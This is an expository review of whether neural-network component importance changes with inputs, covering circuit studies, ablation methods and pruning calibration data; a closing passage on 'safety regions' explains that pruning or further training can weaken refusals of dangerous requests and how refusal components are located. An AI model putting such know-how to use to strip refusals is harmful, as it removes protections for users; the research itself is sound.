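The studies of circuits mostly use short, artificial prompts. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) instead uses realistic data to study three cross-encoders, which are models that read a search query together with a document and score how relevant the document is. The three models have between 33 million and 340 million parameters and were all trained on web search queries from the MS MARCO collection.

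The researchers used four in-distribution datasets, all derived from MS MARCO, and six out-of-distribution datasets on subjects such as finance, biomedicine and Covid-19. For each dataset, they gave every attention head and MLP neuron a gradient score based on how much it helped the model distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. They then listed the top 1% for each dataset and checked which components were on the list for every dataset in a group.

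Much the same components were on all six out-of-distribution lists for MiniLM, the smallest model, but almost none were on all six for the other two models, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large. The number of layers can't explain this difference, because MiniLM and MonoBERT-base both have 12. Those two models do differ in their number of parameters and in their early training, in which MiniLM learned by imitating the attention of a larger model.

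Requiring a component to appear on every list is a strict test. Suppose a neuron in the top 1% on one dataset has a 70% chance of being there on each of the other five, independently. Only 17% of such neurons would be on all six lists, even though any two lists would share most of their neurons. The nearly empty result for MonoBERT is therefore compatible with moderate changes between datasets. But MiniLM passed the same test, so the difference between the models is more convincing than either result alone.

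Vast and colleagues also conclude that the models rely on separate sets of neurons in and out of distribution, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They compared the components shared by the six out-of-distribution datasets with those shared by all ten datasets. The second group is always a subset of the first, because its components must meet the same condition on four more datasets. A component that narrowly misses the top 1% on a single MS MARCO dataset is excluded from the second group, even though it could still be important for that dataset.

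The team suggests that the MonoBERT models have more parameters than they need and may have learned several ways of doing the same thing. Different neurons could then score highest on different subjects while doing equivalent work, much as two grasses can alternate as the dominant species in a meadow while its total yield hardly changes. Testing this would require ablating the neurons on each dataset, because a gradient score doesn't show whether other neurons could do the same work.

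## When is an apparent change in importance only noise or a product of the method?

Two importance scores for one component can differ even if the component matters equally on both sets of inputs. The samples may be too small, or the two measurements may use different stand-in values. Ecologists often explain conflicting results by saying that an effect depends on context. *Addressing context dependence in ecology* (Catford, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mechanistic context dependence, in which the conditions change the effect itself, from apparent context dependence, in which results differ because of confounding factors, problems of statistical inference or differences in method.

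Invasive giant bamboo in Japan is an example of the mechanistic kind. It increases with canopy cover in cold regions but decreases with it in warm ones because light and temperature interact, according to *Context matters in biological invasions*, a summary from C∙I∙B, the research centre of one of the paper's authors.

The causes of apparent context dependence all have counterparts in networks. One is confounding. Rare words are more often capitalised names, so a head that seems to matter more for rare words may be responding to names instead. Statistical mistakes can also create an apparent change or hide a real one. C∙I∙B warns against making too much of a weak relationship or dismissing one because it is "not significant".

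Whether a component's importance appears to change can also depend on whether we measure the absolute or the relative increase in loss when it is removed. Suppose ablating a head raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.5 on news articles and from 2.0 to 3.0 on medical records. The absolute increase is twice as large on medical records, but the relative increase is 50% on both. *Understanding ‘it depends’ in ecology* warns that ecologists can misjudge the size of such a change, its direction or the process behind it, and that analyses pooling many earlier studies are especially prone to all three errors.

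### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, centred on about 2.4 occurrences per million in the lowest band and 100 per million in the highest. To limit confounding, the team used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across bands. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency in the training data.

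The team searched for circuits with a program called ACDC, which tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a prompt that has random words in place of the repeated ones. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, the program permanently deletes the connection. The team ran it three times per condition, with newly drawn words each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

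In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
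| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits extracted for the same word-frequency band overlap by only 0.385. A circuit for rare words and one for common words would probably overlap by about 0.37, which is almost as much, so their low overlap is weak evidence that the model handles the two differently. The extra difference between bands is statistically reliable in every model, but tiny. It also makes little difference to performance, since circuits did almost as well on the other conditions as on their own.

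Connections shared by several conditions account for most of the circuits' performance. In the models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The smallest model is hard to judge because it got only 30 to 67% of the prompts right even when intact. The shared core varies somewhat between bands, and in the largest model two bands' versions of it overlap by 0.66 on average. Connections found in all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in that model.

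Bayat Makou and colleagues explain the pattern by redundancy. Suppose that routes A and B can each do the copying alone, and that the program deletes a route if this reduces performance by less than 0.0006. With common words, deleting A reduces performance by 0.0005, so the program deletes it and must then keep B. With rare words, deleting A reduces performance by 0.0007, so the program keeps A and can delete B. The two circuits have nothing in common, although the effect of deleting A differed by only 0.0002 and either route would have worked for both kinds of word. To support this explanation, the team ranked all the connections by a separate gradient score. Of the connections found in only one condition, 59 to 84% ranked too low to be in a circuit of that size.

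The averages in the table don't show one exception. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands got 71.7% of prompts right on the two rarer bands, where those bands' own circuits averaged about 83%. Circuits from the rarer bands lost no accuracy on the more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections that the others use. That is plausible, but 11 points is a real difference in what the circuits can do, and only comparing circuits of equal size would show whether size explains it.

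It doesn't seem to be a general effect of word frequency. The team extracted another 75 circuits for a second task, choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". These also worked well across bands. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

Another test did not require finding circuits. The team saved the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on another prompt. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. However, these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was always in the last quarter of the network. By then the state probably contains the finished answer. The test is therefore good evidence that the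 model stores the answer in the same form for every band, but weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

Word frequency did change when the models settled on their final answer, which was after 78 to 90% of their layers for rare words and 61 to 72% for common ones. Late layers may therefore matter more for rare words even if the same circuit handles both kinds of word, and exchanging circuits would not reveal the difference.

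### Whole components or single connections

The result also depends on what researchers leave intact when they test a circuit. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes three of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps the three and replaces what the other 47 carry. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most studies of circuits use source-level evaluation.

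They tested the connections common to all five conditions at edge level and at source level. In the largest model, accuracy was 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. The 97% is higher than the 88% that the complete circuits achieved at edge level, so most of the apparent success came from connections outside the set being tested.

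Source-level evaluation can therefore hide a real change in importance. If the test keeps enough other connections, two circuits that depend on different routes may both pass on every kind of input.

Results in field ecology can similarly depend on the size of the plots and the length of the study. *Ecological scale and context dependence* notes that comparisons between studies usually involve a change of scale, unless researchers designed the studies to match, and that ecologists increasingly describe the resulting differences as context dependence. Two network studies can likewise reach different conclusions about whether importance depends on the inputs because one ablated whole blocks and the other ablated neurons.

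### A task in which the rule changes

Finding that circuits work across bands would mean little if the method could not detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

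Seven of the models learned both rules. The team then checked, without using ACDC, whether the rules depended on different components, and six models passed. In one model, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers cut accuracy on copying from 100% to 0% but left the memorised answers intact. Ablating the MLPs in those layers cut accuracy on the memorised answers to 20% and left copying at 99%.

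In those six, ACDC's circuits overlapped by 0.79 when they were for the same rule and by 0.21 when they were for different rules. A circuit for one rule was right only 58% of the time on the other rule, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect a complete change of mechanism.

It is less clear whether the method would detect a partial change. The team excluded the seventh model because its memorised answers also depended on attention. Such mixed cases may be common in models trained on ordinary text, and the control does not show how well the method handles them.

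### A small advantage that is hard to interpret

In every model, circuits did about 2 to 3 percentage points better on the condition where ACDC had found them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.028). Depending on the model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, so it could easily miss a smaller one. These thresholds are approximate because the calculation treats the 15 comparisons for each model as independent, although they share circuits and come from only three draws of words.

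The team repeated the comparison with other stand-in values. The paper describes the procedure as adding the connections unique to each condition to the core common to all five. But with resampled values the gains equal the whole gap between that core and the complete circuits, so the procedure seems to have restored everything outside the core. The advantages are best read as those of complete circuits:

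| Pythia model | Resampled values | Zeros | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 2.3 points | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 160 million | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 410 million | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 billion | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a product of the resampled values, because it disappears with zeros and isn't statistically significant with averages. The table only weakly supports this conclusion. With zeros, the three largest models got under 1% of the prompts right, so no circuit could have had much of an advantage. With averages, the estimated advantage in those models is larger than with resampled values, but it isn't significant (p ≥ 0.093), presumably because the results varied more. The circuits themselves also worked badly with averages, with accuracy between 14% and 43%.

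The team notes, when discussing the "is" or "are" task, that significance under one method but not another doesn't show that the methods disagree. The same caution applies here. There may be a small real advantage, but it is far smaller than the near-total failure of circuits in the two-rule models.

### How a stand-in value can create a change

Ablating a component removes its contribution and inserts a stand-in value. Li and Janson call the first effect "deletion" and the second "spoofing". The stand-in can make the model treat one input as if it were another, or it can conflict with the other components' outputs, producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

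Replacing a component's output with its average, called mean ablation, is less disruptive than replacing it with zero because the average is a typical value. But it is typical only of the inputs used to compute it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that mean ablation still produces abnormal activity on unusual inputs.

A simplified case shows how this can distort a comparison. Suppose that a component's output is a single number h, and that replacing h with a constant a raises the loss by (h − a)². Averaging over the inputs gives

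> I(c; D) = variance of h on D + (mean of h on D − a)²

The variance measures deletion, which is the loss of information about individual inputs that any constant would cause. The other term measures spoofing and grows as the constant moves away from the component's usual output on those inputs.

Now suppose that h averages 2 on prose and 8 on computer code, with a variance of 1 on each. The scores are:

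| Stand-in value | Prose | Code | Half prose, half code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 65 | 35 |
| Average on prose | 1 | 37 | 19 |
| Average recomputed for each column | 1 | 1 | 10 |

When the component's output is replaced with zeros, the component seems 13 times as important on code as on prose. When the output is replaced with its average on prose, the component seems 37 times as important on code. When the average is recomputed for each kind of text, there is no difference. The component distinguishes one piece of code from another exactly as well as one piece of prose from another, so the apparent increase comes entirely from the replacement value.

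### What optimal ablation changes

In this simplified case, the recomputed average is also the constant that does the least damage, so the bottom row shows the scores that optimal ablation would give. In a real network, the best constant may be different. Li and Janson find it by training, starting from the average and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss.

Optimal ablation provably does the least average damage of any stand-in chosen without regard to the input. Zeros, averages and randomly resampled outputs remove the same information as optimal ablation, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing. On the "John" sentences in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11% of the damage done by zeros, 18% of that done by resampled outputs and 33% of that done by averages. At least two thirds of a typical component's score under the older methods therefore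 came from spoofing.

The ranking of components also depends on the method. Li and Janson ranked components by the effect of replacing each one's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. They consider this perhaps the best of the earlier measures when suitable sentences exist. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.83 with the ranking from replacing outputs with their averages, and 0.59 with the ranking from replacing them with zeros.

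Optimal ablation doesn't eliminate spoofing, because a component that normally sends a strong and exact signal may have no neutral value. Li and Janson also acknowledge that training the constants might bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but evidence of self-repair weakens that argument.

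For comparisons between distributions, the larger problem is that the best constant depends on the inputs. In the bottom row of the table, the component scores 1 on prose, 1 on code and 10 on an equal mixture. The mixture scores higher because the component's output also indicates which type of text the model is reading, which matters only when both types are present. A component that only indicated whether the text was code would score 0 on prose or code alone. Refitting the constant for each distribution prevents a false increase, but it can also hide this kind of importance.

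Li and Janson also measure how far ablation moves the output from the intact model's output, not from the correct answer. A head that makes the model worse can therefore look important, although its score would be negative under the ordinary loss.

### Tests for a real change

These problems suggest three tests that a change in importance should pass before anyone attributes it to the inputs.

The difference between distributions should exceed the variation between repeated runs on the same distribution, with fresh inputs drawn for each run. Three runs on each distribution are barely enough. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so every score on one distribution would be higher than every score on the other by chance 1 time in 20. At that rate, about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would pass by chance. Allowing for 144 comparisons requires a probability below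 about 0.00035, and this simple test needs at least seven runs on each distribution to reach it.

The comparison should also be made within one model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled their five models, model size confounded the comparison. The share of connections common to all conditions had a correlation of 0.96 with circuit size in the pooled data, but the average correlation within a single model was 0.01.

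A real change should also appear under more than one ablation method. At least one method should replace the component's output with the same value on every distribution, and another should refit that value for each distribution, because the two approaches fail in different ways. If a method damages the model so badly that it can no longer do the task, its results are not evidence for or against a change.

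Finally, the change should affect behaviour when researchers swap circuits between distributions. They should find one circuit on each distribution, make the two equal in size, and compare them at edge level on the same test inputs. If each circuit does clearly better on the distribution where it was found, the model relies on different mechanisms. The two grasses in the hypothetical meadow would pass this test because each outgrows the other in its own kind of year, but routes A and B in the copying example would fail because either route works on all inputs.

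The exchange test needs the most compute. Extracting the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, on models that are small by current standards. But the test is hard to replace, because the frequency bands passed the test against repeated runs and would have looked like real specialisation without an exchange.

Some earlier findings do well by these standards but don't meet all of them. Bhaskar and colleagues found a BERT head that mattered far more on swapped sentence pairs than on ordinary ones. The difference is much too large to be sampling noise, but they measured it with only one kind of stand-in value.

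## What does pruning lose when importance is measured on too narrow a set of inputs?

Unlike ablating an attention head, which a researcher can undo, pruning permanently deletes the lowest-scoring parts of a network. If those scores came from one kind of input, the pruned network may lack parts it needs for another.

### How the Wanda score works

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so engineers usually prune it after training, without retraining it afterward. They run a small sample of text through the model, usually 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each. They use this calibration data to score every weight, then set a fixed share of the weights, called the sparsity, to zero, starting with the lowest scores.

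Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced one of the most widely used scores, Wanda:

> S = |w| × ‖x‖

Here |w| is the size of the weight, and ‖x‖ is the norm of the input it multiplies, which is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over all calibration tokens. Wanda compares each weight only with the others that feed the same neuron, and at 50% sparsity it deletes the lower-scoring half of each neuron's input weights.

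The score equals the change in the neuron's output, over the calibration tokens, from setting that one weight to zero. It is therefore a zero-ablation score, but measured at the neuron instead of at the model's loss, so it leaves out what later layers do with the change. It also treats each weight separately, although pruning removes billions together. In Ye's small transformers, some joint removals did far more damage than the separate scores suggested.

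Suppose a neuron has two weights and we must prune one of them. The input norms below are invented, and both samples have the same number of tokens.

| | Size of weight | Input norm on prose | Score on prose | Input norm on code | Score on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Weight 2 | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

Pruning deletes weight 1 if it is calibrated on prose and weight 2 if it is calibrated on code. If an engineer calibrates on prose and users then enter code, deleting weight 1 changes the neuron's output by 7.2, six times the 1.2 change from deleting weight 2. Magnitude pruning, an older method that uses only the size of the weights, would delete weight 2 in both cases.

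A sample that mixed enough code with other text would keep weight 1 from being pruned. The squared norms average in proportion to each kind of text's share of the tokens, so weight 1 outscores weight 2 once code makes up about 6% of them. But if code is as rare as it was for the imaginary head at the start, 128 random passages will usually contain none.

Pruning that takes inputs into account still works much better than pruning that ignores them. The language model LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0% on seven tasks when intact. With half its weights deleted, it averaged 54.2% under Wanda and 46.9% under magnitude pruning. Sun and colleagues calculated Wanda's importance scores using passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and described the scores as robust and easy to estimate from a modest sample.

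### What pruned image networks lost

Average accuracy had already proved misleading for pruned image networks. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several sparsities to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. They tested whether each class had gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change. They also counted the images for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among 30 unpruned ones.

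| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The first row of losses is weak evidence, because about 50 of the 1,000 classes would count as affected by chance at the team's 5% threshold, and only 68 did. Pruning may not have caused all of the changed answers either. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers left overall accuracy at 76.7% but also changed 2,019 answers, presumably because the team trained a new set of networks for each comparison. The effects at 70% and 90% sparsity are far too large to be explained by chance or by training new networks. Among the significantly affected classes, the average loss was much bigger than the average gain.

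Many of the images whose answers changed after pruning were hard even for an unpruned network, which got only 39.8% of a sample of them right. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe such images. Of these images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. But 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, also compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent loss from pruning was on images with no clear right answer.

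Pruning also reduced accuracy more on altered images than on ordinary ones. Networks pruned to 90% sparsity were about 5% less accurate than intact networks on ordinary photographs, 8% less accurate on photographs with altered brightness, and 40% less accurate on photographs with shot noise, a kind of graininess.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured what they call prune potential, the share of a network's weights that can be removed before its error rises by more than half a percentage point. They measured it on ordinary test images and on images with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

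| Network | Removable, ordinary images | Removable, altered images | Weights needed for altered images, relative to ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 2.2 times |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 9.6 times |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 2.2 times |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 2.6 times |

Liebenwein and colleagues describe WRN16-8 as fairly stable because its prune potential fell by only 2.3 points, but it needs about twice as many weights to handle altered images. These figures are averages over many corruptions, and for some kinds of noise ResNet20 could lose almost no weights.

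Both teams' methods in these tables rank weights by size alone, without a calibration sample. The inputs that were too narrow were the images used to train the remaining weights and to decide that the pruned network was good enough. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine kinds of corruption in training and retraining, they recovered much of the lost potential. Some corruptions they had left out still caused trouble, and the ones left out were fairly similar to the ones included. They advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur.

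*A Winning Hand* (2021), however, reports that compressing deep networks can improve their robustness out of distribution. Liebenwein and colleagues also cite earlier studies of adversarial images, meaning images altered to fool the network. Some of those studies found pruned networks at least as robust as intact ones, while others found them less robust.

Pruning can improve performance on shifted inputs because a component that helps on the training distribution can do harm elsewhere, as one of BERT's nine core heads did on the HANS sentence pairs. Performance improves if pruning happens to remove more of the harmful components than the useful ones, or if retraining compensates for the useful ones lost. An engineer can't use importance scores from ordinary inputs to predict whether pruning will help or hurt under a shift, because those scores don't measure a component's effect on the shifted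 inputs.

### Does the choice of calibration text matter?

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, tested the claim of robustness on a large scale. They compressed nine language models with four methods, using ten samples from each of five sources, which produced 1,800 compressed models. Two of the methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, removed half the weights, and SparseGPT also adjusted the remaining weights to compensate. The other two were forms of quantization, which stores weights less precisely instead of deleting them.

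The claim held up well for Wanda on LLaMA-7B, where average accuracy was between 52.2% and 52.7% for every calibration source. Quantization was similarly insensitive. With the quantization method SpQR, the best and worst sources usually differed by about 0.2 points. SparseGPT was less stable, leaving Vicuna-7B with 52.7% accuracy after calibration on news articles and 56.3% after calibration on RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web text. This difference is not sampling noise, because accuracy varied by only about half a point between samples from a single source.

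Scores on single tasks varied more than the average score. Pruning Vicuna-7B with ten different samples of news articles produced models that answered between 57.0% and 71.6% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, while a standard measure of how well they predict text hardly changed. Because the samples all came from one source, this variation is due to chance in sampling, and a single unlucky sample could be mistaken for an effect of the source.

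The choice of calibration data can also make more difference at higher sparsity. *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (Ji, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) compared four general text collections on DCLM-7B, a model whose training data is public, and averaged over 20 samples from each. With the pruning method Wanda, the best and worst collections differed by less than 0.1 points below 50% sparsity, by 0.5 points at 50% and by 2.3 points at 60%. At 60%, two of the four collections gave worse results than magnitude pruning, which uses no data.

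More text from the same source didn't close the gap. When Ji and colleagues increased the sample from 64 passages to 2,048, average accuracy changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) reports accuracies between 45.7% and 46.7% for 128 to 2,048 passages per dataset, with no upward trend. We would expect this if importance really differs between sources, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of importance on its own source.

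The best source for DCLM-7B was its own training data, and the worst was Wikipedia, which people generally regard as high-quality text. Ji and colleagues conclude that similarity to the training data matters more than quality. The ordering of their four collections fits that conclusion, though four is a small number to generalize from.

In *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2-Chat 7B on nine tasks and found that calibrating on a task's own data mostly didn't help. Among ten data sources, the task's own gave the best result on only one of the nine tasks, about as often as a source picked at random would. On e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the pruned model scored 55.4% when calibrated on e-SNLI data and 59.6% when calibrated on data from an unrelated pronoun puzzle.

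This is evidence against a simple matching rule, but the model was too weak for some of the tests to show much. Even before pruning, it solved under 6% of the harder maths problems and got 51% on the pronoun puzzles, where guessing gets 50%, so it had little ability on these tests for good calibration to protect.

The layout of the text made a much bigger difference. Passages with one maths question followed by padding gave an average of 20.5% over the nine tasks, compared with 38.0% for passages full of maths questions and answers. The Pile, a varied collection of ordinary text, gave 38.2%, and random letters and digits gave 27.8%. Poor calibration text can therefore ruin the model, even if it is hard to say which sensible text is best.

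### Averages that hide a loss of coding ability

Most of these tests were of general knowledge and common sense, and the results were averages. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* that such results can conceal large losses in other abilities. They pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, using four different choices of calibration data. Average accuracy on two commonsense tests varied by only 2.85 points across the four. Yet the pruned model kept just 0.4% of the intact model's coding score when calibrated on C4, compared with 52.3% when calibrated on a mixture of four kinds of text.

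SparseGPT uses the calibration data twice, first to choose which weights to delete and then to adjust the rest. The gap could therefore come partly from the adjustment. Wanda leaves the surviving weights alone, so any difference must come from which weights it deleted. These are the retention figures for Wanda at 60% sparsity on another model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Maths | Average |
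|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (magnitude pruning) | 2.2% | 54.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 14.5% |
| C4 (web text) | 63.9% | 89.6% | 8.7% | 28.2% | 47.6% |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 54.8% | 89.3% | 34.5% | 52.9% | 57.9% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 63.4% | 88.9% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 61.5% |

In the code column, the mixture preserves more than five times as much as C4. An engineer who looked only at the commonsense column would miss this, because there the choice of data hardly matters as long as some is used. The difference is direct evidence that the weights that matter for code are partly different from those that matter for web text. Pruning on C4 alone is like removing a drought-tolerant grass after a run of wet years, when nothing seems to depend on it.

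Even an average over all four abilities can hide differences between sources, because gains in one ability cancel losses in another. With Wanda on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the averages for four single sources differed by at most 0.92 points, but their scores differed by up to 7.2 points on general ability and 7.1 on code.

### Mixed text and text the model writes itself

The equal mixture in the table uses 128 passages, as the other rows do, with 32 from each of four pools. When SparseGPT pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B, this mixture preserved more of the model's ability on average than any of 15 single sources. Its lead over C4 grew from 4.6 points at 30% sparsity to 18.8 at 60%. Giving maths or code a larger share of the mixture improved that ability but weakened the other and lowered the average.

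This comparison gives the mixture an advantage, because its four pools match the four abilities on which Xu and colleagues tested the models. When they repeated it on tasks they hadn't used to build the mixture, the mixture still beat C4 by 20 points on LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the new tasks measured the same broad abilities. The study didn't test other languages or safety-related behaviour, so it can't show whether a balanced sample protects an ability nobody thought to include.

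The best sample would often be the training data, but most developers keep it secret. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) proposes having the model generate its own calibration text instead. Ji and colleagues did something similar. They gave the model the first few tokens of a real passage, let it continue, and discarded the 20% of results that were least predictable to the model. At 60% sparsity under Wanda, DCLM-7B's accuracy was 64.7% with this generated text, compared with 64.4% with the real training data and 62.1% with Wikipedia.

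Ji and colleagues suggest that a model mostly writes patterns it has learned well, so its text gives a cleaner estimate of importance. But that text could also leave out rare material. In Xu and colleagues' tests of SparseGPT on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model retained 46.7% on average with the earlier self-calibration method, compared with 40.0% with C4 and 58.8% with the mixture of real text. When they prompted the model separately for each of the four abilities and selected varied passages from the results, it retained 57.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B, this last method beat the mixture.

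For models that reason at length before answering, the sample used to measure importance needs to include that reasoning. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) finds that maths solutions with explicit steps preserve maths ability better than ordinary training text does, but leave the model 2.2 points worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model's own answers worked best overall, but they lost this advantage when the researchers removed the reasoning that came before them.

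### Deleting whole experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers each contain a set of separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The others contribute nothing to that token. Researchers can therefore see the dependence on inputs directly by counting how often the router chooses each expert for each kind of text.

School maths problems use fewer experts than general text does, according to *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026). If importance is measured on maths problems alone, a score that includes how often the router picks an expert will mark the experts idle on maths for deletion, even if they are useful for other subjects. Changing the calibration text from general to maths altered the set of deleted experts over three times as much as drawing a new sample did. A real change in importance should exceed the variation between repeated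 runs in this way.

An expert's importance seems stable within one domain. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) finds that one dataset can identify the experts in DeepSeek-R1 that matter for other datasets in the same domain. Its method needs only 25 examples per domain.

A model pruned for one subject can lose very little accuracy on that subject. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, with half its experts removed after calibration on maths, scored 89.8% on school maths problems, compared with 89.1% for the full model. After calibration on code, removing half the experts lowered the score on a programming test from 93.3% to 89.6%, while removing only a quarter gave a score of 93.9%.

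Measuring importance on one subject can make the pruned model worse at others. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) compares three calibration sets on two tests. Calibrating on maths gave the best result on maths questions, while C4 gave the best result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A deliberately varied set was best on neither test but had the highest average score.

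Models that also process images behave similarly. Calibrating on conversations about natural photographs gives low scores to the experts for charts, because those conversations rarely use them. In *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), adding other material to the sample recovered 13.9 points on questions about charts for Qwen3-VL with half its experts removed. Scores on two other tests barely changed, and a third rose by 4.1 points. Half the experts therefore seem to be enough for all these tasks, but pruning based on the original sample kept the wrong ones.

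Such gaps don't always come from the choice of experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* compares two general text collections, C4 and Zyda-2, for calibrating the pruning of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With either collection, 86.2% of the deleted experts were the same, yet the model scored 23.0% on MMLU after calibration on C4, no better than guessing, and 41.0% after Zyda-2. The few experts that differed may have been crucial, but the method also replaced each deleted expert with a constant fitted to the calibration text, so the constants differed too. According to the paper, its multiple-choice comparisons don't separate these two explanations.

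### When narrow data does little harm

The studies that found little effect mostly deleted half the weights or fewer, compared several collections of general English text, and averaged scores over general tests. Those that found a large effect deleted more weights or whole experts, and tested abilities that the calibration text barely exercised.

The amount deleted probably matters because some weights are unimportant on almost any input. Light pruning can remove only those, while heavier pruning must also remove weights that matter for some inputs. Xu and colleagues note that an earlier analysis found C4 competitive for preserving coding ability at moderate sparsity, but in their own tests at 60% sparsity it preserved almost none.

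The effect of calibration data also depends on the pruning method. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the choice of calibration data changed average retention by 18.8 points under SparseGPT but only 4.4 under Wanda. Wanda's scores may be less sensitive to the data, but Wanda also performed much worse than SparseGPT on this model at 60% sparsity. Its average retention never exceeded 39% with any calibration set, which left less room for differences. On Qwen2.5-7B, which kept more of its abilities, C4 and the mixture differed by 13.9 points even under Wanda.

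Bandari and colleagues' result doesn't fit this division neatly, because their calibration sources ranged from maths to pronoun puzzles, and matching the source to the tested task still didn't help. The model's weakness at several tasks or the moderate sparsity may explain this. Nobody has yet varied sparsity, calibration source and tested ability together on a strong model altered only by the deletions, so it is uncertain how much each factor matters.

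## Do safety mechanisms stay where researchers found them?

Pruning or further training can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A developer who knew which components produce refusals could protect them and change the rest. Several teams report finding such components, often after scoring components on a single collection of harmful requests.

Researchers call such a set of weights, neurons or layers a safety region. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose that it should meet three criteria:

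- Reliability: altering the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- Locality: altering the region leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- Convergent identifiability: different collections of harmful requests lead researchers to the same region.

Reliability and locality require a region's importance to be high on harmful requests and low on ordinary ones. According to Li and colleagues, most earlier work had checked both to some extent, but nobody had checked convergent identifiability. Without that check, anyone who refers to "the model's safety neurons" is assuming that neurons found with questions about weapons also produce refusals when a question is about drugs, is in another language or is part of a long conversation.

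### Four methods and ten datasets

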